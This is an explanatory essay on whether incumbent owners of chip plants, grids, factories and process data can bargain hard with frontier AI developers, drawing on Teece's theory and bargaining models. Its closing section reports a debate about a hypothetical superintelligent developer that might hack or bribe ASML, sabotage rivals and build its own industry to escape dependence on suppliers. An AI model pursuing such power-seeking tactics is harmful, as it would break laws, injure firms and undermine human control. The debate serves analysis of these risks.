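# Bargaining power of physical-asset incumbents over frontier AI developers

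## What asset owners control and what bargaining power means

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models. Training these models and running them for customers takes chips, memory and a great deal of electricity. Turning their output into medicines, cars or delivered parcels takes laboratories, factories and trucks. Other firms own most of these assets, and many of those firms were in business decades before the first AI company. An asset owner here means an established firm that controls plants, grids, laboratories, logistics or process data that AI developers need. Process data is the record of how physical work is done and how it fails, such as machine logs, sensor readings and experimental results.

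Bargaining power is the ability to get a deal on favourable terms. Asset owners with a lot of it could in principle charge high prices, make safety testing a condition of supply, or refuse to serve a developer that deploys its systems recklessly. Either of the last two would be a check on AI companies that needs no new law. If asset owners have little bargaining power, developers will set the terms and keep most of the money. Much depends on which asset is involved and on whether its owner wants to sell something, buy something or build something jointly with the developer.

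### The assets and their owners

The owners of chip and memory plants are suppliers. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those processors. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* that the company told investors its capacity depends on a handful of chip and memory makers, mainly East Asian.

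Utilities, grid operators and power-station owners are also suppliers, as are the few manufacturers of large gas turbines, one step further up the supply chain. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, analyst Harrison Rolfes named computing power, memory and energy as Anthropic's biggest hurdles and did not count regulation as one.

Factory owners, by contrast, are mostly the developer's customers. A carmaker pays for access to a model that plans production or guides a robot, much as a law firm pays for one that reads contracts. The carmaker becomes a partner if it also lets the developer learn from its production lines. Laboratories are customers too, but they become partners more naturally, because someone has to make and test the molecules a model proposes. Shipping lines, warehouse operators and parcel carriers buy AI to plan routes and stock. They can also be suppliers,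 since a developer whose software takes orders for physical goods needs someone to deliver them.

Process data usually belongs to whoever runs the factory, laboratory or fleet. An owner who licenses it for a fee is a supplier, and one who shares it in return for a better model is a partner. If the customer breaks the contract, a manufacturer that has already handed over ten years of machine logs has little left to withhold except next year's logs, whereas a utility can stop delivering power the next month.

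A refusal hurts a developer more when it comes from a supplier than from a customer. Without chips or electricity, a developer has nothing to sell, but when a single factory cancels, the developer loses one account among thousands. Customers do have the advantage that they can leave at little cost. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that Anthropic has committed itself to enormous payments for cloud computing, while its own customers can leave at any time.

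### The companies in between

Plant owners and developers often have no contract with each other. TSMC makes chips to Nvidia's designs, Nvidia sells them to a cloud company such as Microsoft or Oracle, and the cloud company installs them in a data centre and rents them out. *On Labs and Fabs* (Aguirre, 2024) traced this chain from the makers of lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, through chip plants, chip designers and cloud providers to the AI developers. It profiled 25 companies and examined all 300 possible pairings among them. It found strategic partnerships throughout the chain, and those at the developers' end were mostly with cloud companies. At the time, Anthropic operated at only one stage of the chain, while Alphabet, Google's parent, designed chips, ran a cloud and built frontier models.

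*OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (AIStockWire, 2026) puts OpenAI's signed computing contracts at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion. More than half of the $1.57 trillion total goes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, none of which runs a chip plant. These figures are face values and include optional amounts. Technology analyst Nick Patience, writing on the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, put the company's commitments at roughly $895 billion. The totals are rough, but on either count the developer's direct counterparty is usually a cloud company.

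A scarce asset can give power to someone other than its owner. Patience observed that the large cloud companies own most of Anthropic's capacity and so have considerable say over its costs. Nvidia's influence is less direct and comes from backing smaller cloud companies that compete with the large ones. In November 2026, it said this support would become "disciplined and selective". If a turbine or memory maker raises its prices, the cloud company may absorb the increase, pass it on, or use the shortage to justify charging even more.

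The parties also hold stakes in one another. TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *AI: TSMC, the Other AI Central Bank, Steps In* (Parekh, 2026), which draws on reporting by Nikkei Asia. These investments are small compared with the computing contracts, but they give TSMC a reason to want its customers' customers to grow. Some suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. OpenAI plans to buy Google's in-house AI chips, and Oracle plans to rent them out (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Google's TPU Moment*), so Google stands to profit from the growth of a company that competes with its own models.

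### Generic, specialised and cospecialised assets

An asset owner's bargaining power depends on how easily each side could replace the other. Most later writers use terms from the economist David Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. A complementary asset is something an innovation needs to earn money, such as manufacturing, distribution or after-sales service. Teece classified these assets by which side depends on the other.

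A generic asset is general-purpose equipment that doesn't need to be tailored to the innovation. Teece's example is a running-shoe factory, where all the machinery can be ordinary except the moulds for the soles. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026), which studies companies that sell AI for particular professions, classifies computing power as generic because anyone can rent it.

With a specialised asset, the dependence is one-way. Hydari and Muzaffar's example is a firm's proprietary data about its field, which shifts the advantage towards the firm, although the AI could in principle work with other data.

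A cospecialised asset and the innovation it supports depend on each other. When Mazda introduced rotary-engine cars, it needed special repair shops, which had little other use. For AI, Hydari and Muzaffar point to professional sign-off, such as a licensed accountant signing a conclusion that a model helped produce. The model lets the accountant handle more work, and the client cannot rely on the conclusion without the accountant's sign-off.

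There is reason to be careful in applying these labels to physical assets. Computing power is generic for a company that sells accounting software and needs a modest amount of it, but this is much harder to believe for a developer that signs contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars to secure enough of it.

The other concerns the direction of one-way dependence. Hydari and Muzaffar define a specialised asset as one that depends on the innovation, which leaves the asset's owner exposed. Teece also described the opposite case, in which the innovation depends on the asset. Container shipping needed trucks more than truckers needed containers, because a trucker could switch back to flatbed loads at low cost. TSMC looks more like the trucker, because its most advanced lines can also make phone processors, whereas a developer cannot easily get its chips made elsewhere. A factory that has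 rebuilt its production line around one developer's model depends on that developer, and would have to rebuild again if the relationship ended.

### Hold-up

Investments that cannot move create the risk economists call hold-up, in which one side demands better terms after the other has spent money it cannot recover. Teece explained that this risk arises with specialised or cospecialised assets because one or both parties must commit capital that becomes worthless if the relationship breaks down.

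Suppose a utility must spend 30 on a substation that only one developer's data centre can use, and that the electricity will then create value of 100 for the two parties to share. If they agree terms before construction, they share a net gain of 70. An even split gives them 35 each, so the developer pays the utility 65, which covers the substation and leaves 35. If the utility builds first and negotiates afterwards, the 30 is already spent whether or not they reach a deal, so they bargain over the full 100. An even split then gives each party 50, but the utility keeps only 20 after the cost of the substation. A utility that foresees this will ask for a commitment before it builds.

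One such commitment is a take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer pays for an agreed volume whether or not it takes delivery. Anthropic has minimum-spend agreements of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, according to AIStockWire. These contracts protect the supplier's investment but take away much of the buyer's freedom to buy elsewhere later.

Hold-up threatens plant owners as well as developers. Teece described petrochemical companies that license a production process designed around a secret catalyst. The licensee owns the plant, the pipes and the land but depends on the licensor for catalyst for as long as the plant runs. If the licensee breaks the agreement, the licensor can stop supplying the catalyst, and the plant may have to close. A manufacturer that designs its operations around a model only one developer can provide is in much the same position.

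### Dividing the gain

An outside option is what a party can get elsewhere if the deal fails. A factory owner might use a rival developer's model or an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A developer might work with another factory or in another industry.

The standard way to turn such fallbacks into a prediction comes from the mathematician John Nash. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set it out, Nash's solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the status quo:

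(u₁ − q₁) × (u₂ − q₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are what the two sides get from the deal, and q₁ and q₂ are what they have without it. When the parties are dividing money and neither minds risk, this gives each side its fallback plus half of what the deal adds.

Suppose a plant owner and an AI developer can create 100 together. Without a deal, the owner can earn 70 with a rival's model and the developer can earn 20 elsewhere, so the deal adds 10. If they split that gain equally, the owner gets 75 and the developer gets 25. If the rival's model then falls behind and the owner can earn only 10 with it, the deal adds 70, and an equal split of the gain gives the owner 45 and the developer 55. The plant is as productive as before, but its owner gets 30 less because the alternative to the deal is now worth less.

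That calculation treats the fallback as money a party has whether or not talks succeed, which is often wrong. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that realistic bargaining, with offers and counter-offers, leads to Nash's split only if the disagreement point is chosen correctly. That point should be what the parties receive while they are deadlocked, or what they would be left with if an outside event ended the talks. An alternative that a party can take only by leaving the talks for good affects the deal only if it beats what the party would have got by staying.

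An owner's alternative changes the split only if the threat to leave for it is credible. Suppose that neither side earns anything during a deadlock and that both are equally patient, so that they would settle on 50 each. If the owner's alternative is worth 10, the developer knows the owner won't leave, and the split stays at 50 each, where the simple rule gave the owner 45 and the developer 55. If the alternative is worth 70, the threat is credible, so the developer has to match the 70 but has no need to go higher. The owner then gets 70 and the developer 30, where the simple rule gave them 75 and 25.

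Some laboratory evidence supports this. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, criticised the habit of plugging outside options straight into Nash's formula, and reported an experiment in which the prediction based on credible threats performed well. But that prediction depends on a rule that a party hears the other's latest offer before leaving. If negotiators can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects their own offer, several outcomes become possible, including some in which a "final offer" works.

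A plant owner's bargaining power depends on how quickly it can switch models. A rival model that already runs on part of the production line earns the owner money during a dispute, so it counts in full toward the owner's bargaining position. A rival that would first need eighteen months of testing is only an outside option, which has no effect on the terms if it is weak.

Competition among buyers can matter more than either. The survey by Binmore and colleagues includes the case of one seller with a single indivisible good and two possible buyers. If two developers would each pay up to 100 for the same block of chip capacity, the only stable price is 100, because at any lower price the developer left out could offer the plant owner more. The owner then gets all the gains from the deal. If the second developer would pay only 60, the price can lie anywhere from 60 to 100. If there is a second,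 equally good plant with capacity to spare, the advantage passes to the buyers.

### Impatience

Time is the other source of bargaining power. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two parties take turns to propose a division, and the value of the deal to each of them shrinks with every round that passes. Each side offers the other just enough to make refusal pointless. Suppose the developer keeps a fraction d of the value after a month's delay and the owner keeps a fraction k. If the developer opens and offers are a month apart, its share is:

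(1 − k) ÷ (1 − d × k)

Suppose the developer loses 10% a month (d = 0.90) and the owner loses 2% (k = 0.98). The developer then gets about 17% if it makes the opening offer and about 15% if the owner does. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears, and each side's share becomes the other side's rate of loss divided by the sum of the two rates. For the developer this is 2 ÷ (10 + 2), or one sixth. The owner gets the other five sixths only because it loses less by waiting.

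The table shows how patience and fallbacks together affect the way the owner and the developer would divide the same 100, with the developer's alternative fixed at 20. "Impatient" means that the developer loses 10% a month and the owner loses 2%.

| Situation | Owner's alternative is 70 | Owner's alternative is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives pay during a deadlock; equal patience | 75 / 25 | 45 / 55 |
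| Alternatives require walking out; equal patience | 70 / 30 | 50 / 50 |
| Alternatives pay during a deadlock; impatient developer | 78 / 22 | 68 / 32 |
| Alternatives require walking out; impatient developer | 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 |

Losing a good rival model lowers the owner's share by 30 in the top row, 20 in the second, 10 in the third, and 0 in the bottom row. An owner has little need for an alternative when the developer is in a hurry. In the bottom row, impatience alone would reduce the developer's share to 17, but the developer gets 20 because it could leave for an alternative worth that much.

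Competition to release the next model suggests that developers are the impatient side. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that less than a third of it went on serving customers. A delay in new capacity would therefore threaten future models at least as much as current sales, and the developer's loss would depend on what its rivals did in the meantime. Owners can be impatient too. A utility that has already built a substation loses money every month the substation stands idle, while a chipmaker with a queue of buyers loses little by waiting.

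Bargaining power also depends on whether delay costs each side a fixed sum per round or a percentage of the deal. The result is much harsher with fixed sums. In that version of Rubinstein's model, the side with the lower cost takes the entire gain if it makes the opening offer, however small the difference in costs. Real contracts are unlikely to be that one-sided, but fixed monthly bills, such as minimum payments for computing that a developer cannot use until it has electricity, weaken a negotiator more than the percentage version would suggest.

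The calculations above assume two parties. Binmore and colleagues report that when three parties take turns making proposals and must all agree, any division can be a stable outcome, provided that no party loses more than half the value by waiting a round. A deal that needs the consent of a chip designer, a cloud company and a developer is such a case, so the two-party figures are a guide to which way a change shifts the terms but a poor guide to the exact split.

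### Price, safety terms and pace

Asset owners could have power over price, safety terms or pace. Power over price lets an owner take a large share of the money, in fees, prepayments, equity or data rights. Power over safety terms lets an owner get conditions into a deal that limit how an AI system is built, tested or used and are meant to prevent harm. Power over pace lets an owner make developers build or deploy more slowly than they would like. An owner can have a lot of one kind of power and none of the others.

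Suppose a plant owner could insist on an independent safety test of every model before it runs on the production line, and that the test would cost the developer 8. If the owner values the test at 3, it will do better to skip the test and ask for a higher price, even if its bargaining position is very strong. If the owner values the test at 12, perhaps because a malfunction could wreck its machinery, it can get the test even from a weak position by accepting a price that is lower by 8 or a little more. So when the parties can pay each other freely, whether the contract includes a safety term depends mainly on how much of the harm would fall on them, and bargaining power determines who pays for the term. Harm to other people counts only to the extent that liability, reputation or conscience makes one of the parties care about it.

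A threat to cut off supply must also be credible. TSMC could turn one developer away and sell the same capacity to the next in line, but a utility that cut off a developer with a dedicated substation would lose the income from that substation.

An owner's power to raise prices does not necessarily let it control the pace of AI development. In Rubinstein's basic model, the parties agree at once because both can foresee the outcome and neither gains by waiting. A stronger owner gets a larger share of the money, but the date of the deal does not change. Delays occur when the parties misjudge each other's position, when an owner is willing to give up revenue to slow a developer down, or when there are not enough chips or electricity. Such a shortage slows developers even if no owner wants it to, and the resulting high prices give owners a reason to build more.

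## The case that asset owners hold the stronger hand

The company that invents something often earns less from it than the companies that manufacture, sell and repair it. Much of the case for asset owners in AI builds on Teece's 1986 explanation of this pattern. If that explanation holds for AI, developers will have to give a large part of the gains to the firms whose plants, power and customers they need.

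### Teece's argument

The profit goes to the owners of complementary assets when four conditions hold:

1. Other firms can copy the innovation. Appropriability is the term for how well an innovator can stop them, so here appropriability is weak.
2. The industry has settled on a dominant design, a basic form of the product that most producers adopt, like the Model T among early cars.
3. Making or selling the product at a competitive price takes specialised or cospecialised assets, and these are scarce.
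4. The innovator does not own those assets and cannot build or buy them in time.

Owners of specialised assets gain bargaining power once a dominant design emerges. Before then, producers are trying out different designs and making small numbers with general-purpose equipment, so the owner of a specialised plant has little to offer them. After the design settles, producers compete on price, volumes rise, and whoever owns the right plant or sales network can choose between the innovator and its imitators. Teece thought that in the rare case where established firms have an "airtight monopoly" over specialised assets and the innovation is easy to copy, those firms could conceivably take all of the profit.

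An innovator whose product is hard to copy is much better placed, because it has time to build or buy what it lacks and no imitators are bidding against it for the same assets. Teece regarded products this well protected as the exception. Cardiac pacemakers, for example, were easy to imitate, so the companies with the best access to specialised marketing won.

### EMI and the CT scanner

Teece's main example is EMI, a British company that sold records, films and electronics. In the late 1960s its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield worked out how to produce cross-sectional images of the body, and in 1973 EMI introduced its CT scanner in the United States. The machine was far more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so buyers needed training, support and servicing. EMI could not provide these and was slow to realise how much they mattered.

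Competitors could take a scanner apart and copy its main features, although courts later upheld some of EMI's patent claims. Two of those competitors, General Electric and Technicare, already sold and serviced medical equipment. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. A year later the US government started requiring approval for purchases of expensive medical equipment, which severely shrank the market. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare.

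Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize in October 1979. The same year, the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a rescue takeover by Thorn Electrical Industries, which later sold the scanner business to General Electric. EMI continued to receive royalties, but it had lost its lead in scanners.

General Electric beat EMI by building its own scanner, not by charging EMI for access to its service network. Very few manufacturers could build their own frontier model, so the comparison works only if they can get a good imitation from somebody else, such as a rival developer or the maker of an open-weight model.

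Explanations of why EMI failed also differ. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, blame the cost of the race to stay ahead, which consumed all of EMI's revenue from the scanner. Teece thought a partnership with a company like Siemens would most probably have given EMI what it lacked. If Teece is right, a developer can avoid EMI's fate by finding good partners, but they won't help much if the race was the problem, because the developer will still have to spend everything it earns on the next model.

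### Between customers and suppliers

Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued in May 2026 that AI companies and their investors are wrong to bet that whoever has the most capable model will capture the value it creates. In their view, model makers are stuck between customers who can switch instantly and suppliers who each have a monopoly in their own layer. On the supply side, they focus mostly on advanced chips, which are in short supply.

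Proponents argue that AI developers lack the network effects that protected the profits of many earlier software companies. People stay on Facebook because their friends are there, but nothing similar ties a business customer to a language model. The business sends text to the model and gets text back, and it can change suppliers by changing a setting. It also keeps the data it would need to adapt another model to its work.

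A developer that raises its prices too far will lose customers, some of them to cheap open-weight models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo put the price of MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 for the same number.

That comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Customers were paying about 22 times as much for Claude, which they probably wouldn't do if MiniMax were a close substitute. MiniMax limits what Anthropic can charge for work that both models do well, but it has little effect on the price of work that only Claude can do.

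There is better evidence that customers respond to price. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform that gives developers access to many models. Between June and July 2026, the number of OpenAI tokens passing through Vercel nearly doubled, but their value at list prices rose by only about 15%, so their average list price fell by roughly 40%. These customers may simply have moved to OpenAI's cheaper models, but that would still show that they cared about price.

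Switching takes longer in a factory, where the owner has to test a new model first. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) points out that published configurations and adaptation tools can let a business reuse parts of its data-processing and testing systems when it switches. Even so, the claim that customers can leave instantly is much more plausible for a firm that uses AI to write reports than for one that has built a production line around it.

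Cospecialised assets are supposed to be valuable, but an owner whose plant is cospecialised with one developer's model also finds it hardest to leave that developer. Owners are in the best position when AI developers need their plant and it works about equally well with any developer's model.

### How easy a frontier model is to copy

Grogan (2026) argues most bluntly, in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, that anyone can copy these models. Training data comes mostly from the public internet, and published reports describe the main techniques for training efficiently. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched one of OpenAI's reasoning models at a reported training cost of under $6 million. Grogan concluded in March 2026 that the large general-purpose model had become a commodity, and that any lasting data advantage would come from using models in particular businesses.

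Anthropic's annualised revenue has since grown from $14 billion in February 2026 to more than $47 billion in May, according to the company announcements that Peterson collected. This doesn't refute Grogan, because commodity producers can grow quickly too, but it fits poorly with the description "the era is over".

Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, came to a more mixed verdict in 2024. Patents give little protection, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind the leading language models, in 2017. On the other hand, training a good model takes know-how that people acquire by trial and error, and a developer can keep its model's weights secret. (Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training.)

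Secrets of this kind can leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access to its Llama model, someone posted the weights online. Startups and academic groups built on them, and by the end of the year 30% of the language models they had introduced derived from Llama or its direct descendants. Customers still went on adopting closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Imitators with a leaked model would still need the computing power and the people to make the next one.

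The condition about a dominant design is only partly met. Azoulay and colleagues think the transformer may well be one, though they allow that another design could displace it. But Teece expected firms to compete mainly on price once a dominant design was established, and frontier developers still compete largely on how capable their models are.

### Anthropic's profits

Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay addresses evidence that complicates their argument. Anthropic had just told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $4.8 billion the previous quarter, and its first operating profit, around $559 million, or about 5% of revenue. They replied that the company reportedly expected to return to losses later in the year, and that nobody outside it knew how it had booked its revenue and costs.

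Anthropic did better than it had forecast. Its revenue for the quarter passed $11.5 billion and its adjusted operating income was positive, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* (Stanciuc, 2026). A month later, *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company expected another adjusted profit and that its 80% margin excluded the cost of training models.

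An 80% margin before training costs suggests that customers can't easily switch to something nearly as good. If they could, competition should have pushed prices down towards the cost of running the models.

The best reply is that developers can't keep the money they earn. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that a developer has to put every dollar into the next training run, because its rivals will catch up if it stops. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Anthropic's recent history fits this reasonably well. Peterson reports that in 2025 it had operating losses of more than $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion.

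This reply strengthens the case for only some asset owners. Computing power is a large part of the cost of training, so the race moves money from developers to cloud companies, and through them to chipmakers and utilities. A factory owner gets a better model from the race but none of that money.

AI developers have to pay the owners of sales channels for access to customers. Cloud companies run online marketplaces where their customers can buy AI models, and 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 passed through them. By Peterson's account, the fees came to about $351 million, or 16% of those sales, so Anthropic still kept 84% of what the customers paid.

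### Organisation as the scarce input

Garicano and Saa-Requejo also argue that most organisations are short of internal authority, proprietary data and the ability to overcome resistance, not intelligence. In most applications, they say, a slightly better model helps much less than redesigning the work. A tax authority could use a frontier model to look for fraud, but existing models can already do much of that analysis. Its constraint is that it must justify every adverse decision in law and defend it on appeal.

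A historical example is the digitisation of American hospital records. The United States spent $27 billion on it under a 2009 law, but more than a decade later physicians spent about half their day on records and a quarter with patients. The technology was available, but hospitals did not know how to use it well.

*The Deployment Wall* (2026) draws on Teece for a similar argument about businesses and proposes a way to score how ready an organisation is to use AI. Developers seem to agree that this is a bottleneck. According to Peterson, Anthropic has committed $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who will build AI systems with customers.

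But the scarce thing here is the ability to reorganise a plant, which its owner may lack. A manufacturer with excellent machines has little to bargain with if its management cannot change how people use them. If Anthropic's engineers learn to reorganise factories, they can apply what they learned in one to the next.

A more general objection is that developers may learn from use. Google beat Microsoft in search because more searches improved its results, which attracted more searches, even without network effects like Facebook's. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that this may happen in coding but doubt it will happen in machine-tool manufacturing, where the data sits on the customer's own servers and corporate contracts usually bar the developer from training on it.

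Those contracts may protect less than they seem to. Hydari and Muzaffar note that a company whose AI agent runs the customer's workflow can see which tools the agent calls, where the work fails and which outputs people accept or correct. The company can use that knowledge to improve its products without training a model on the customer's data. A plant owner that wants to keep its advantage would have to restrict what the developer observes as well as what it trains on.

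### Answerability as an asset

*Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) extends Teece's theory to "accountability assets", which include an accountant's sign-off on a model's work, review procedures and records of how a decision was made. These assets let an organisation defend an AI system's output to a regulator or a court.

The value of such an asset depends on how hard the output is to check and whether responsibility for it can be transferred through a contract, insurance or certification. Anyone can check data extracted from a standard form against the original, so a business can buy that service from the cheapest provider. Responsibility often cannot be transferred. A physician, for example, remains responsible for a clinical decision even if an outside system recommended it.

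Their examples come from law, auditing, medicine and procurement, but the idea carries over fairly naturally to physical assets. The operator of a chemical plant holds the permits and is responsible for an explosion, no matter which model controlled the valves. A developer can't take over that role by releasing a better model, because it would have to become a licensed operator or work with one.

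It is less clear that this earns the operator much money. Hydari and Muzaffar offer a theory with illustrations and have not measured who earns what. Because the operator is answerable, it also bears the loss when the model makes a mistake, and part of any better price it obtains will only compensate it for that risk.

The advantage can also fade. Hydari and Muzaffar acknowledge that responsibility becomes easier to transfer when insurers, certifiers and regulators develop ways to handle it, and that easier checking has a similar effect. They cite automated investment advice in the United States, where firms worked within the existing rules for investment advisers and regulators later clarified what they expected of an algorithm. Similar guidance for factory control systems would make the permit holder's judgement less valuable, though the permit would still be necessary.

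*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) goes further and claims that AI is making judgement itself abundant, which leaves verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance as the scarce complements. The institutions it discusses are courts, universities, legislatures and licensing bodies. A plant owner benefits from this scarcity only indirectly, because the regulator that grants its permit can grant the same permit to a competitor.

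### The same theory with different winners

Azoulay and colleagues also start from Teece, and they also expect established firms with complementary assets to win. The established firms they have in mind are large technology companies. They name six assets that a developer needs:

- computing infrastructure for training
- the capacity to run models for customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring performance
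- large amounts of non-public training data
- feedback from users that improves the model

The list does not include factories, power stations or warehouses. Applying the theory means identifying the scarce asset, which depends on what you think the bottleneck is. Azoulay and colleagues ask who will be able to build foundation models, and expect a few companies to dominate while newcomers build applications on top. Garicano and Saa-Requejo ask who will gain from using the models, and expect a large part of the gains to go to the businesses that use them well, provided that model makers continue to compete.

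If the forecast by Azoulay and colleagues is right, a factory owner would be buying AI from a handful of companies, some of which also own the cloud platforms that their smaller rivals depend on. With fewer alternatives, the owner would get worse terms, however good its machines were.

Azoulay and colleagues see one way out, in which a "rogue" technology giant such as Meta keeps giving its models away. The economist Joshua Gans, replying to them, did not believe that would happen. Garicano and Saa-Requejo want a coalition of medium-sized countries to fund an open-weight model one or two steps behind the best. The proposal is sensible on their own terms, but by making it they concede that the competition their argument depends on might not last without public money.

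Gans's more basic objection was that nobody may yet know which asset matters. In the 1990s many people, Gans included, expected the telecoms companies to win the internet economy because they owned the last stretch of cable to each user. Instead, the winner was mostly Google, which did not exist when that worry began and which solved the problem of too much information. The owners of data centres and power lines might likewise turn out not to hold the asset that matters in AI.

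The analogy is an imperfect test because regulators spent those years trying to force telecoms companies to open their networks, and largely succeeded. The companies might have kept more of the money if regulators had left them alone. Still, the analogy is a good reason not to assume that an asset everyone needs will earn the most.

### Needed as a group or needed individually

Asset owners won't necessarily earn much just because developers earn little. Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, observed that the pioneers of widely useful technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create, and classed AI among these technologies. Much of the rest can go to consumers. A carmaker that saves money with AI keeps the saving only until its rivals have it too. If AI cuts the cost of making a car by $1,000 for every carmaker, competition will push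 prices down by close to $1,000.

The same problem limits what an owner can charge a developer. AI developers that want to move into manufacturing need factories, but they rarely need a particular one. Suppose a developer wants a single factory for training robots. The best available factory is worth 100 to it and the second best 95, and neither owner loses anything by taking part. The owner of the best factory can charge at most about 5, because above that the developer would do better to pay the second owner next to nothing. If all the owners refused together, the developer would lose the full 100.

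Even if developers can't do without factories, an individual factory owner may have very little bargaining power. An owner with no close substitute, such as TSMC in advanced chips, has a great deal. Competing manufacturers could in theory hold out together, but an agreement to do so would often break competition law.

Teece thought that owners could rarely lock up a specialised asset without a government's cooperation. His example was a country that closes its market to a foreign innovator, which then has to license its technology to local firms. In effect, the government turns those firms into a cartel. How much they gain depends on what the country offers. A country that is the cheapest place in the world to manufacture the product can claim part of the innovator's worldwide profit, while one that offers only its own customers can affect only the profit on sales to them. By that standard,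 Taiwan could ask AI developers for far more than a country whose factories are similar to those elsewhere.

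## The case that frontier developers will keep most of the gains

The argument for asset owners depends heavily on customers being able to leave a developer for something nearly as good. If one developer gets far enough ahead, customers lose that option. Its model is then scarce, much as TSMC's production lines are now, and the owners of factories, warehouses and laboratories have to compete for access to it. People who expect developers to win also think that AI will get better at replacing whatever an owner withholds. A developer with enough AI engineers could design its own machines, or help a weaker supplier catch up.

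Competition among asset owners can be very expensive for them. Suppose a developer auctions exclusive use of the leading model to two carmakers. Before the price of the model is counted, the winner's profit would rise by 100 and the loser's would fall by 20. Each carmaker will therefore bid up to 120, the difference between winning and losing. If both bid that high, the winner pays 20 more than it gains from the model, and both carmakers end up 20 worse off than if nobody had sold it.

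Developers mostly sell the same model to everyone today, and the example fails if a second developer has an equally good model, because the losing carmaker can buy that one. So how much of the gains a developer can keep depends a lot on how long its lead lasts and whether an asset owner can wait until it ends.

### The exchange over ASML

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI organisation Forethought, and Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, argued online about whether the first company to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could outgrow the rest of the world's economy. They called the company OpenBrain, after the fictional leading company in *AI 2027*.

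Davidson objected that OpenBrain would need other firms' knowledge, skills and machines to expand as fast as it could, and that those firms might refuse to help unless they got a large fraction of the value. His example was ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If OpenBrain's AI and ASML's know-how together produced a better machine, Davidson wasn't sure which company would get the profit. ASML could wait six months and deal with the second-best developer instead. OpenBrain could try to overtake ASML on its own, but that would be slower, and the second developer could team up with ASML and close some of the gap with OpenBrain.

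Kokotajlo didn't think Davidson's point about ASML changed the basic picture, because in the scenario only OpenBrain has superintelligence. It might buy ASML in a hostile takeover. It could also offer ASML's suppliers enormous sums to supply OpenBrain instead, and then build its own machines in less than six months. Some of the other routes Kokotajlo listed are crimes, such as hacking ASML to steal its data and bribing its staff. ASML was also about the best example Davidson could have picked, since robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing come from many firms, which would find it very hard to hold out together.

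Davidson agreed that ASML was one of the hardest cases for OpenBrain, but thought many other parts of the chip supply chain had monopolies about as strong as TSMC's. He didn't expect hacking to work, because these companies already guard against it and keep much of what they know on machines with no internet connection or in people's heads. Going directly to ASML's suppliers would also be slow, because ASML built its factories from many years of their output, and even a far more efficient company would need months to replicate those factories.

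He conceded that OpenBrain could take more of the gains if its AIs were extremely good at strategy and persuasion, and that military pressure could help, as it did under colonialism. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that OpenBrain might use sabotage or other means to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence for years, leaving ASML with no other developer to wait for.

Davidson ended with the points he thought mattered most:

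- how much AI improves once AI systems take over AI research
- how fast industry can grow by the end of that improvement, which depends partly on how hard it is to build robots that quickly build more robots
- how long OpenBrain remains the only company with superintelligence, which depends on its lead and on whether it dares to sabotage rivals
- whether OpenBrain can take nearly all the gains from trading with firms it needs, which depends on its AIs' powers of persuasion, on how few experiments they need to rediscover those firms' know-how, and again on how long its monopoly lasts

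Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much a good price would help ASML. Davidson thought firms with plenty of money could keep up by buying AI and new physical technology. Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain would keep its best AI for itself and refuse to sell anything that could help a competitor. It would sell other products, spend the cash on materials and labour, and build its own robot industry until it no longer needed its suppliers. If that is right, ASML could negotiate a very good price and still end up powerless. It would then be better off with a right to use the best model than with a higher price, though it would need some way to enforce that right.

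### Who can afford to wait

Davidson and Kokotajlo both had a period of about six months in mind. Davidson meant the time until a second developer catches up, so delay erodes OpenBrain's position by ending its lead, whereas Kokotajlo meant the time until OpenBrain has its own chip-printing machines, at which point ASML loses its monopoly, so delay hurts ASML.

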